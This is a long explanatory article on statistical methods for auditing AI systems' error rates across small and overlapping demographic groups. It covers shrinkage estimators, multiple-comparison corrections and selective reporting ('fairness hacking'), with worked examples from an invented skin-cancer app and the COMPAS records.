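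The invented skin app missed 101 of 372 cancers overall, or 27.2%, which can serve as the target. The variance of a single result is 0.272 × 0.728, or 0.198. Suppose tests of similar apps suggest that true miss rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. The variance across groups is then 0.07², or 0.0049, and *λ* is 0.198/0.0049, about 40. For darker-skinned women, *w* is 20/60, or one third, and the shrunken rate is ⅓ × 40% + ⅔ × 27.2%, or 31.4%.

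| Group | With cancer | Own miss rate | Weight on own rate | Shrunken miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned women | 200 | 25.0% | 0.83 | 25.4% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 150 | 28.0% | 0.79 | 27.8% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20 | 40.0% | 0.33 | 31.4% |
| Darker-skinned men | 2 | 50.0% | 0.05 | 28.2% |

The rates for lighter-skinned people barely change. The rate for darker-skinned men now comes almost entirely from the overall average, and the gap between the two groups of women has fallen from 15 points to 6.

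Shrinkage adds some bias but greatly reduces random variation. If the assumptions hold, the raw rate for a group of 20 is typically about 10 percentage points from the true rate, and the shrunken rate about 6. The statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein showed in 1961 that shrinkage can reduce the total squared error across a set of averages, whatever the true averages are.

The estimates depend heavily on the assumed spread of 7 points. Empirical Bayes instead estimates the spread from the test data, by taking the observed spread between groups and subtracting what chance alone would produce. For the skin app, the formula that Herlihy and colleagues use gives a spread of zero, because the four rates differ slightly less than expected by chance. With zero spread, *λ* is infinite and every group gets the same estimate, 27.2%. A developer could then publish a table showing no gaps, based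 on data in which the app missed 8 of 20 cancers in darker-skinned women. Four groups are far too few to estimate a spread, and the method works better with dozens.

### Better targets

The overall average is a poor target for darker-skinned men, since 350 of the 372 people behind it are lighter-skinned. A better target would use what the table shows about skin tone and sex separately. Among lighter-skinned people, the miss rate is 3 points higher for men than for women. Among women, it is 15 points higher for those with darker skin. Adding both differences to the 25% for lighter-skinned women predicts 43% for darker-skinned men, well above the 27% average. (The prediction is itself shaky, since the 15 points rest on 20 women.)

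Structured regression, the method that Herlihy and colleagues propose, automates this reasoning. It models each group's rate as the sum of a baseline, a contribution from each attribute, such as being over 80, and a contribution from the group's exact combination of attributes. It can also include other factors that might explain errors, such as how often patients had been in hospital the year before. A penalty called the lasso pushes these contributions towards zero unless the data support them. With no penalty, the method returns the rate measured in each group separately, and with a very large one it returns a single average for everyone. Cross-validation sets the penalty between these extremes by repeatedly fitting the model on part of the data and checking it on the rest.

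Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, share information between related groups before calculating error rates. Their method requires a system that gives each person a risk score, usually to flag those above a threshold. A false negative rate uses only whether each sick person's score crossed the threshold, not how far above or below it the score was. The method instead fits a statistical model to the whole distribution of scores across related groups, then calculates each group's error rates from that model. The model must describe the scores well.

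*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a third method, which also builds each group's rate from an overall level, a contribution from each attribute and terms for their combinations. It needs only the groups' average results, their sizes and one estimate of variance shared by all groups. It chooses how strongly to shrink the rates using a formula by Stein that estimates the error of the shrunken rates without knowing the true ones. Because the method does not need individual records, several customers of one AI developer can pool their tables of results. A hospital with six patients in a group can then improve its estimate using other hospitals' results for the same group, which are usually a closer match than results for other groups at the same hospital.

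### How much these methods help

In all three papers, the researchers drew small samples from a dataset large enough for its rates to be treated as the true ones, then checked which method's estimates came closest to those rates.

Herlihy and colleagues drew 20 samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions of diabetes patients. Structured regression was much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Simple shrinkage did about as well, though structured regression was slightly better in small groups and empirical Bayes slightly better in large ones. The main advantage of structured regression was its usable confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. An auditor would need about 1.6 times as many people to narrow an interval by 20% through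 added data alone.

Model-based metrics did worse in that comparison, and their intervals missed the true value too often. But the comparison was somewhat uneven, because structured regression had a term for each exact combination of race, age and gender and model-based metrics did not. The method did better in Miller and colleagues' own tests, one on the same hospital records and one on five million simulated people scored for heart disease risk. In each of six simulated settings, at least one version of the method was more accurate than estimating each group separately, with the largest gains in the smallest groups. Its intervals were also slightly too narrow.

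SureMap's clearest gains came from pooling data across customers. Khodak and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, and treated 50 other US states and territories as separate customers. When each had a tenth of its data, SureMap roughly halved the error of separate estimates in a typical state, and was more accurate in all but two of the 50. Halving the error normally takes four times as many people. On speech recognition, the error of separate estimates was 2 to 3.5 times as large as SureMap's. With a single customer's data, SureMap beat every rival method on hospital records and census data, but only matched simple shrinkage on speech.

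These results provide little evidence about the smallest groups. Khodak and colleagues reasonably excluded groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data from their scoring, because nobody knows the true rate for such a group.

The value that estimates are shrunk towards seems to matter more than the shrinking itself. Kawano and colleagues estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from a tenth of the questions. Shrinking the estimates towards a common average hardly improved on estimating each type separately. Adding information on how difficult the questions had been for earlier models, and on how the task types were grouped, cut the typical error from 8.2 points to 5.9. For demographic groups, comparable information might be the error rates of an earlier version of the system or the quality of each group's photographs.

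Another way to borrow information from other groups is to generate artificial test cases. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) trained a generative model on the whole test set, used it to create artificial members of a small group, and tested the system on them. This estimated performance in small groups more accurately than the real test data alone, although they warn that an imperfect generator can add noise. Artificial cases also make it easier to read too much into a result, since a report could print "10,000 tested" for a group with only ten real people in the test set.

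### When the badly served group looks average

Auditors split results by group to find people whom a system serves unusually badly. The main objection to shrinkage is that it moves those people's results towards the average. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased towards "less disparity" and could make a system look fairer than it is.

Suppose the app's true miss rate for darker-skinned women is 40%. With 20 cancers, a *λ* of 40 and a target of 27.2%, the shrunken rate would average 31.4% over repeated tests. It would understate the true rate, which favors the developer, in more than 99% of those tests, compared with about 42% for the raw rate. By the usual measure, the shrunken rate would still be slightly more accurate, with a typical error of about 9 percentage points rather than 11.

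Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, runs a website that reports how many heart attack patients die within 30 days at each hospital. Death rates at small hospitals are noisy, so the website's model shrank them towards the national average, about 15%. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, examined 377,615 cases from 4,289 hospitals, half of which had treated fewer than 80 heart attack patients. Patients died more often at small hospitals, and earlier research had found the same after allowing for how ill the patients were. The model nevertheless attributed the excess deaths to sicker patients and rated the small hospitals as about average. George and colleagues asked whether this result came from the data or from the model's assumptions, and concluded that it was a mistake.

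A model can include interaction terms, which allow a combination such as dark skin and old age to have an error rate beyond what its parts predict. When Miller and colleagues simulated scores that depended on such combinations, a version of their method without interaction terms was much less accurate than separate estimates. They suggest checking whether the model predicts held-out scores in each group better than a simple description of that group's own scores, and returning to separate estimates if it doesn't. But including interaction terms does not solve the problem for the smallest groups. Evidence that a group departs from the pattern can come only from its own members, and if there are six of them, the penalty will usually keep the term near zero. In SureMap's tests, most of the gain came from the overall average and single attributes, and terms for pairs of attributes added nothing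 or made the results slightly worse.

Another reply is to test whether the simpler model fits. A goodness-of-fit test compares a model with and without certain terms to see whether the extra terms explain more than chance would. Herlihy and colleagues used such a test on the results of five commercial speech recognition systems, which made the most errors for Black men. When they treated the 4,282 recordings as independent, they found strong evidence of an interaction between race and gender. When they averaged the results for each of the 105 speakers, which is the sounder analysis, they found effects of race and of gender but no clear interaction. The test can also give false positives. In artificial data where groups differed only in their number of diagnoses, the p-value for an interaction between age and race rounded to 0.000. A significant result is therefore a reason to look closer,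 and when the groups are small, a non-significant result is only weak evidence that the simpler model fits.

A better check, from George and colleagues, is to combine the small groups. No one can verify the estimate for a group of 20, but ten such groups make 200 people. If the shrunken rates predict 58 missed cancers among 200 new patients from small groups and the app misses 76, the target is too low for small groups as a whole. The Medicare model failed a check of this kind. George and colleagues instead shrank each hospital's estimate towards those of hospitals with similar patient numbers and facilities, which largely corrected the predictions. The check can still miss one badly served group among nine well-served ones.

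The simplest reply is to print the raw and shrunken rates side by side, with the group's size. A reader of the table for the skin app can then see that 31.4% began as 8 misses in 20 and that two thirds of the weight is on the overall average. This stops a developer from presenting an assumption as a measurement, though it doesn't settle which figure is closer to the truth. It takes so little work that there is little excuse for leaving it out. Shrunken rates are useful for deciding which groups to test next, but they are poor evidence that a gap is small, because the method makes gaps smaller whatever their true size.

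### Groups that will always be scarce

Some groups will always be too small to measure separately. A country may have only a few hundred people with a given combination of ethnicity, disability and age, and an auditor might reach five of them. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that the usual definition of fairness, roughly equal measured performance in every group, becomes meaningless for groups this small.

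They set out conditions that any replacement should meet. These include not setting a lower standard for disadvantaged groups, which they call minimal justice, and not rewarding anyone for collecting less data. They argue that a 2018 proposal by Michael Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies each group's disparity by its share of the data, fails both conditions. If a system is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data, the weighted disparity is 0.7 percentage points, which passes a limit of 1 point. If the auditor raises the group's share to 20% and nothing else changes, the weighted disparity is 14 points and the system fails.

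Shrinkage has a milder form of the same defect. If the true miss rate for darker-skinned women is 40%, testing the AI on 20 of them who have cancer gives an average shrunken rate of about 31%, and testing it on 200 gives about 38%. A developer that publishes only shrunken rates therefore looks better if it tests fewer people from the groups it serves worst.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose using the limits of the confidence interval to test whether a system works well enough for each group, instead of equally well for all. Their "optimist" presumes that the system meets the standard until the data show that some group falls below it, while their "pessimist" presumes that it fails until the data show that every group is above it. If the system is right about 18 of 20 people in a group, their formula gives limits of 79% and 101%. The optimist could not conclude from this that the system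 falls short of any standard, even 100%, and the pessimist would accept only that it meets standards up to 79%.

The researchers acknowledge that the optimist's rule gives developers a reason not to look for failures. In their tests on 18 datasets, the optimist's score generally rose with more data. But they used the added data to train the models, which improved them. More test data does not improve a finished system and can only expose its failures, so the concern still applies to audits.

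The pessimist's rule removes that incentive, but the paper's formula is again the Wald interval, which would pass a group of two if the system made no errors on them. With Wilson's method, a group with no errors needs at least 25 members before the pessimist accepts that accuracy is above 90%. Testing all 2,592 groups at that minimum size would require 64,800 people without a single error, which no real system could achieve. The rule is workable only for a shorter list of groups, chosen before testing because there is reason to expect harm. Where only five members of a group can be reached, the table should list the error rate as unknown.

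## Testing many groups at once

A test at the 0.05 level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when two groups' true error rates are equal. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a system that has the same error rate for every group, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The number of possible tests grows much faster than the number of groups. Twelve groups make 66 pairs. If the auditor compares each pair on both the false positive rate and the false negative rate, at three settings of the system's threshold, that makes 396 tests. On average, about 20 will be significant at the 5% level even if there are no true differences. These false alarms tend to occur together, because each group belongs to 11 pairs and an unrepresentative sample from one group can affect them all. Comparing each group with a fixed target instead cuts the 66 comparisons to 12.

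### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose an auditor tests whether a system's error rate exceeds a fixed target in each of eight separate groups. The table lists the p-values from smallest to largest, with the limit for each under three common corrections.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
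| 2 | 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |
| Groups flagged | 5 with no correction | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.00625, and only the first group meets that threshold. The correction controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false alarm across all the tests. Each of the eight tests has at most a 0.625% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one can't exceed the sum of those chances, 5%. This holds even if the tests are related.

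Holm's method controls the same error rate as Bonferroni but tests the p-values in order, from smallest to largest. The auditor compares the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, and stops at the first one above its limit. Here the second p-value, 0.007, is just below its limit of 0.00714, and the third is above its limit. To see why the looser limits are safe, suppose that five of the eight groups truly meet the target. The auditor can flag at most three other groups before wrongly flagging one of these five, so the limit at that first mistake is no higher than 0.05/5. The chance that any of the five p-values falls below 0.05/5 by luck is at most 5%. Holm's method flags every group that Bonferroni flags and sometimes more. Bonferroni's main advantage is that it converts easily into wider confidence intervals.

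The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. With eight groups, the limit for the *k*th smallest p-value is *k*/8 × 0.05. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value. Here the fourth p-value, 0.021, is within its limit of 0.025, and none of the larger ones are within theirs, so the auditor flags four groups. If the auditor flags every group with a p-value below *t*, at most 8*t* false alarms are expected, so when *k* groups are flagged, the share of false alarms is at most about 8*t*/*k*. Setting this share to 0.05 gives the limit, *t* = *k*/8 × 0.05.

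A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over many audits, so all four flags in a particular audit could be wrong. But if no group exceeds the target, every flag is false, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Benjamini–Hochberg therefore protects a system with no disparities from false flags as well as Bonferroni does, and is more lenient only when there are real disparities.

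### Groups that overlap

An auditor could keep the list short by testing only broad groups, such as women and men, but this can miss differences between narrower groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which half of a population is Black and half white, half of each race is male, and a system approves only Black men and white women.

| | Men | Women | Both |
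|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White people | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A system that rejects every Black woman and every white man, but no Black men or white women, can still have equal rejection rates by race and by sex. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, even when it is unintentional. Detecting it requires testing intersectional subgroups, and ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations.

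Auditors usually want to test broad and narrow groups together, such as women, Black women and Black women under 25. The same people then appear in several tests, so the p-values tend to rise and fall together. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections remain valid but become stricter than necessary. In the extreme case, an auditor who entered the same group eight times would have run only one distinct test, but the Bonferroni threshold for the p-value would still be 0.00625.

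Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to take account of the overlap. In each of several hundred repetitions, the auditor calculates how far each group's gap has moved from its original value, adjusts these movements for group size and records only the largest. Call the value that the largest movement stays below in 95% of repetitions *t*. For a group with more than about 1% of the data, the lower limit for its gap is then

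observed gap − *t* × *σ* / √(group's share of the data)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of individual results. Because *t* comes from the worst group in each repetition, the limits for all the groups should hold at once in 95% of audits. Such limits are called simultaneous bounds. If two groups are nearly identical, their gaps move together in every repetition, so including both barely increases *t*.

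Without the adjustment for size, the gaps for the smallest groups would be so erratic that they would determine the limits for every group. An earlier version of the formula in the same paper avoided this by giving small groups little weight, but its limits were useless for all but the largest groups. In the final version, the margin for a group with less than about 1% of the data quadruples each time the group's share halves. These wide margins reflect how little the data reveal about very small groups, but they make the method no help with those groups.

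In one simulation with 4,000 cases, Cherian and Candès bounded a prediction method's success rate in 1,275 overlapping ranges of a variable. The method was designed to succeed 90% of the time. They could state with 95% confidence that it succeeded at least 80.2% of the time in every range that covered a fifth of the scale. The guarantee is only approximate in small samples. In other simulations, all the bounds should have held together in 90% of audits. They did so in 81% to 87% of audits with 100 to 400 cases, and in 88% to 91% of audits with 1,600.

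Cherian and Candès use Benjamini–Hochberg to find badly served groups. The usual proof that it works assumes independent tests, but they show that it also works for overlapping groups when each result is either right or wrong and the target is known in advance. They applied it to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants in the US will reoffend, using records that the news organization ProPublica had obtained on 6,781 people. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and set the false discovery rate at 10%. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, a useful addition to ProPublica's analysis, which had concentrated on race.

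They also looked for groups in which people whom COMPAS labeled high-risk were less likely than average to reoffend. The method flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the three flags may reflect a single finding about young white women. A false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly, so counting one real problem three times leaves more room for a false flag elsewhere on the list.

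### Empirical likelihood

Two papers from 2026 replace the bootstrap with empirical likelihood. The auditor gives each tested person a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and measures how unequal the weights must be for the weighted data to show a particular gap. The auditor rejects a gap of zero if it requires very unequal weights. With *n* people and weights *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the test statistic is −2 times the sum of the logarithms of *np*ᵢ. It follows a chi-squared distribution, so the auditor can look up the cutoff for rejection instead of simulating it. With several groups, the weights must match all the candidate gaps at once, which gives a joint confidence region.

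In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared empirical likelihood with the first version of Cherian and Candès's bootstrap. They simulated 2,000 audits for each combination of two kinds of data, three sample sizes (2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 people) and 2, 5 or 10 separate groups. The 95% regions from empirical likelihood contained all the true gaps in 94% to 95% of audits, compared with 89% to 93% for the bootstrap. A simplified version of empirical likelihood took a few seconds for a set of simulations that took the bootstrap 50 minutes, but its coverage fell to 91% with ten groups and 2,000 people.

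None of the groups in the comparison overlapped, so it left out the hardest case for other methods. The theory behind the joint region also fails when the auditor tests whether the gaps are zero for a group and all of its parts together, such as women, younger women and older women, because the gaps for younger and older women determine the gap for women overall. The simulation of flagging used even fewer groups, only two. Its false discovery rate stayed below 2%, which is reassuring but is little evidence of how flagging would perform in an audit of 50 groups.

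*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* also awards a "certificate of fairness" whenever the test finds no significant difference, so almost any system would receive one if the sample were too small. Cherian and Candès instead certify a group only if the data show that the system serves it adequately.

The second paper, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), starts from a gap the auditor is willing to tolerate and offers different tests for two purposes. One test is for formally declaring that a group's gap exceeds the tolerance, where a false declaration would be a serious mistake. The others are for early warnings, where missing a real problem is worse than raising a false alarm.

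The main simulation divided 1,000 people into 26 separate groups of about 38 each. It ran every kind of audit 100 times, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%. The tolerance was a quarter of the standard deviation of individual results. The table compares the formal test with the more sensitive of the two warning tests when the results follow a bell curve.

| True situation | Measure | Formal test | Warning test |
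|---|---|---|---|
| No gap in any group | Audits with a false flag | 0% | 30% |
| Every gap exactly at the tolerance | Audits with a false flag | 5% | 90% |
| Half the groups 0.25 standard deviations above it | Violating groups found | 19% | 58% |
| Half the groups 0.25 standard deviations above it | Average share of flags that were false | 4% | 16% |

The warning test found three times as many of the violating groups, and most of its flags were still correct in that case. However, an audit of a system with no gaps had a 30% chance of a false flag. The paper's large-sample formula helps explain this. For a single group, the warning test amounts to an ordinary one-sided test at the 8% level plus an unrelated 5% chance of a random flag. The random flags come from comparing two halves of the same group, which doesn't show how that group compares with others.

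Together the two parts raise a false alarm 12.6% of the time when a gap is exactly at the tolerance. An ordinary one-sided test at the 12.6% level would have the same false alarm rate and detect more real violations. It would detect 80% of violations of a size that the warning test would detect 74% of the time. Distinguishing warnings from formal findings is valuable, but an auditor can do so by running a familiar test at a looser significance level.

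*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* also analyzes COMPAS. Among defendants labeled high-risk, it finds with 90% confidence that Black defendants were at least 2.51 points more likely than white defendants to reoffend. This certifies that the gap exceeds a tolerance of 1 point, but not 3. The true gap may still exceed 3 points, since *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* gives a 90% interval of 2.2 to 5.5 points from the same 2,174 records. Cherian and Candès had a lower limit of 1.87 points, though they used 2,525 records. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* then gives intervals for many smaller groups without correcting for the number of groups. It describes a gap of at least 12 points for white women over 45 as certified, based on 27 people. A result from such a small group, picked from a long list, needs a correction before anyone calls it certified.

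### Whether to correct at all

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces the risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, but it also makes real gaps harder to detect. With 683 people in each of two groups, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%. If it is one of 20 tests and the auditor uses a Bonferroni correction, the chance falls to 41%, and restoring it to 80% takes about 1,300 people per group. In the invented skin app example, a single test had only about a one in four chance of detecting a true 15-point gap in missed cancers. If that test were one of 20 and corrected in the same way, the chance would be about one in 20.

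The required sample size rises slowly after that. With Bonferroni, a thousand tests require about three times as many people per group as a single test. An auditor can often find the extra people in a large group, but not in a group with only 40 members within reach, so the correction mainly affects the smallest groups.

People who oppose correction argue that the evidence about one group does not depend on how many other groups the auditor examined. If the app misses 40% of cancers in darker-skinned women, testing it on men over 60 doesn't make that figure less alarming. The choice of which tests to count together is also somewhat arbitrary, and a developer can exploit it. Suppose the developer adds eight well-served groups, all with p-values over 0.5, to the list above. The limits for the original groups halve, and Benjamini–Hochberg now flags one group instead of four, even though nothing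 about the system or those four groups has changed.

In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) trained a model on a US survey of medical spending to predict how much care people would use. They treated 134 yes-or-no attributes, including race and widowhood, as possible sources of unfairness. The table shows the gap by race on three measures, with ordinary 95% intervals and with intervals corrected for 134 tests.

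| Measure | Gap | Uncorrected interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | −12.1 points | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 points | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Share predicted to need much care | −8.4 points | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

The first two gaps stop being significant after the correction. Meding and Hagendorff use this to show why correction matters, but the error rate is at least as good an example of its drawback. The uncorrected p-value for the error rate is about 0.0007, which is strong evidence by most standards. It misses the corrected limit only because the list contains 133 other attributes. Few auditors would look at race only because it happened to stand out among 134 attributes. If they had planned to test only the error rate by race, they would have had nothing to correct for.

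The case for correcting for multiple comparisons is strongest when nobody had a particular group in mind before testing. Meding and Hagendorff also simulated 100 people with 1,000 random attributes and a system that was equally accurate for all of them. At the 0.05 level, about 50 of those attributes should show a significant gap by chance. Anyone who tests enough attributes can therefore accuse any system of bias, and the largest gap in a long list will usually overstate the true one. A false accusation can also harm people whom the system does serve badly, if the developer spends its time fixing the wrong problem.

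One reply, which mostly holds up, is that the two sides have different tasks in mind and each task needs its own rule. An auditor testing a single claim written down beforehand needs no correction. An auditor screening for possible problems can use no correction, or a generous false discovery rate such as 20%, as long as nobody treats a flag as a finding. Suppose 4 of 40 groups are badly served. An uncorrected screen might catch three of them and would falsely flag about two of the other 36. The auditor can then recruit new people from those five flagged groups and correct for five tests instead of 40. Retesting the original people would not work, because the same luck that produced a false flag would still be in the data.

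This plan works only if the second stage happens. Without it, the badly served groups get only a list of suspected problems, and the developer has been accused on weak evidence. For groups too small for a second sample, screening is the most that statistical testing can offer.

Choosing a standard for formal findings is harder, because papers disagree about which mistake is worse. Cherian and Candès protect the people in each group by applying the stricter family-wise standard to certificates of good performance, arguing that "false flags are less problematic than false certificates". *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* reserves its strict test for declaring a violation, which protects the developer. A sensible rule is to be strict about whichever claim people will act on without checking further. A hospital that buys an app because of a certificate is unlikely to test it again, whereas a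 developer accused of a violation almost certainly will.

Whether a correction is needed also depends on the claim. A claim that at least one group is badly served needs one, because each extra group tested is another chance to be wrong. A claim that every group is adequately served needs no correction if each group must separately pass a test, at the 5% level, showing that its error rate is below a set limit. This claim can be made wrongly only if every badly served group passes by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many groups are tested. However, even the small groups then need samples large enough to pass.

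*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests reporting significant excess as well as flags. Significant excess is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. A gap of 5 points with an interval from 0.9 to 9.1 has a significant excess of 0.9 points. Unlike a simple flag, this measure distinguishes barely significant gaps from large ones. The paper also averages it over all groups, but padding the list is again a problem because each extra group with no significant gap lowers the average.

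### Choices made after seeing the results

An auditor can correct only for the tests that are counted. Many choices that affect a result are left out of the count because the auditor makes them during the analysis. Meding and Hagendorff call the deliberate misuse of such choices fairness hacking. It resembles p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result, except that a developer usually wants to find no significant difference between groups.

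Meding and Hagendorff describe two forms of selective reporting. In the first, someone keeps the same measure of fairness but adds or drops groups until the results look right. This is an ordinary multiple comparisons problem, and the corrections above work if the report includes every group tested. In the second, someone tries several measures and reports only the convenient one. The corrections don't help with this, because the measures may give different results even with unlimited data. In one simulation, Meding and Hagendorff built a very large difference in accuracy between two groups into a system, and three of the measures still showed no significant bias. In the medical survey, 8 of 12 measures indicated bias against Black people and 4 indicated bias against white people.

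The dispute over COMPAS followed this pattern, though Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of hacking. ProPublica showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both were right, and an imperfect program generally can't satisfy both standards when one group reoffends more often.

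A developer can get different scores for the same model without changing the measure. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained 61,440 versions of a model on US census data to predict who has public health insurance. They scored each version by the largest difference between any two racial groups in either the true positive or the false positive rate, so 0 means no difference and 1 is the worst possible score. They then varied only the evaluation: whether they compared the racial groups separately or merged them into "majority" and "minority", whether they kept or dropped certain small groups, and whether they used all the test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles County alone. These choices give 2 × 2 × 7, or 28, ways to score the same model.

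For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst of the 28 scores differed by at least 0.9. One typical model scored 0.64 in the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 in another. Noise probably explains a good part of this, because the smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data and a single person's result can change its rates a lot. But a developer can exploit noise just as easily as a real difference between evaluations. Merging all the minority groups often hid differences between them, and a developer could defend that choice most easily, as a way to get larger samples.

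*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) reports that measures of fairness routinely contradict each other, but its evidence is weak. Alsayed tested face recognition on four groups and summarized the disagreement between accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates in a single index. The groups are based on the first letter of people's names, from A–F to S–Z, so the results don't measure demographic bias. In the published results, all three measures also rank the groups in the same order, with A–F best served and S–Z worst.

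The index seems to show disagreement because high accuracy is good and high error rates are bad, and the formula doesn't reverse one to match the other. The formula gives about 0.9 for the published results. Perfect agreement is supposed to give 0, and Alsayed counts anything above 1 as substantial disagreement. With accuracy reversed, the result is about 0.02. The published accuracies are also inconsistent with the error rates. A group with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3% must have an accuracy between 95% and 97%, but the table lists 90%. The medical survey and COMPAS are much better evidence that the choice of measure matters.

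### Deciding in advance and reporting everything

The standard defense against hidden choices is pre-specification, or writing the plan down before anyone sees the results. An audit plan should name the groups, the error measure, the system's threshold, the reference group, any exclusions and the correction for multiple comparisons. Meding and Hagendorff recommend registering the plan publicly so that outsiders can compare it with the report, as many medical and psychological researchers do. They also recommend that auditors justify their choice of measure in advance. For an error rate, this means saying who is harmed by each kind of mistake.

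Pre-specification is a weaker safeguard when developers test their own systems. A developer can try 28 evaluations in private, register the one with the most favorable result and then run it again for the public report. To prevent this, someone else has to hold the test data, or collect new data after the developer has registered the plan.

A plan made in advance can't include a problem that nobody expected, so auditors should still explore the data, provided they label what they find as exploratory. They need some limit on how they define new groups because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect system is unfair to the group made up of everyone it got wrong. Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the test data in two, using one half to search for badly served groups and the other to test them. The second half then provides a fair test of however many groups the search produced.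 This leaves only half the data for testing, which is enough for a group of 2,000 but usually not for a group of 40.

Readers have to take less on trust when an audit reports all its comparisons. With all eight p-values from the list above, they can apply whichever correction they prefer, or none. If they learn only that "one group showed a significant disparity", they can't tell whether the auditor tested one group or 100, or whether three other disparities lost significance under a stricter correction. Published tests of police facial recognition have compared groups without correction, and readers can judge how that affects the results only if they know how many comparisons there were.

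The same applies to the choice of evaluation. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the scores from every reasonable way of evaluating a model, a method they call multiverse analysis. This takes little computing for a finished model, since its predictions stay the same and only the scoring changes. They acknowledge that some of the 28 evaluations in their study would be bad choices, such as those that leave out small groups. Publishing all of them still lets readers see whether the developer's headline figure is typical or the best of the 28.

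## How chance inflates measured gaps

Few readers can take in 40 error rates at a glance, so many reports condense them into one number that describes how unequal they are. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, collected the measures that researchers and fairness software use and added the variance, which they had not seen used for this purpose. The table shows the variance and three of the existing measures, calculated from the invented skin app's overall error rates (8%, 9%, 10% and 15%).

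| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest minus smallest rate | 15 − 8 | 7 points |
| Largest divided by smallest rate | 15 / 8 | 1.9 |
| Average distance from the mean | (2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 4.5) / 4 | 2.25 points |
| Variance | (2.5² + 1.5² + 0.5² + 4.5²) / 3 | 9.7 squared points |

The mean here is 10.5%, the plain average of the four rates. Some reports instead measure distances from the overall rate, which is 8.7% for the app and gives an average distance of about 2.2 points. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 3.1 points for the app. It is easier to read than the variance because it is in percentage points.

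All of these numbers depend heavily on the error rate for darker-skinned men, which is 15% because the system made 6 errors in 40 people. With two fewer errors, their rate would be 10%, the difference between the largest and smallest rates would fall from 7 points to 2, and the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.25. Choosing between a difference and a ratio is partly a value judgment, but the ratio also has the practical flaw of being undefined when the best-served group has no errors.

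### Why noise makes gaps larger

Suppose a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten groups, and is tested on 100 people per group. Each measured rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the ten rates will differ by chance. The University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts*, a reference for engineers who monitor factory output, shows that the highest and lowest of ten noisy measurements are on average 3.08 standard errors apart. In this example, that is 9.2 percentage points.

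The worst group in such a test will typically have an error rate of about 15% and the best 5% or 6%. A reader would conclude that the system fails some people nearly three times as often as others. Chance alone produces a gap of more than about 13 percentage points in about one test in 20.

The next table gives the average gap between the worst and best groups when every group's true error rate is 10%.

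| Number of groups | 100 people each | 400 people each | 1,600 people each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 7.0 points | 3.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 9.2 points | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |
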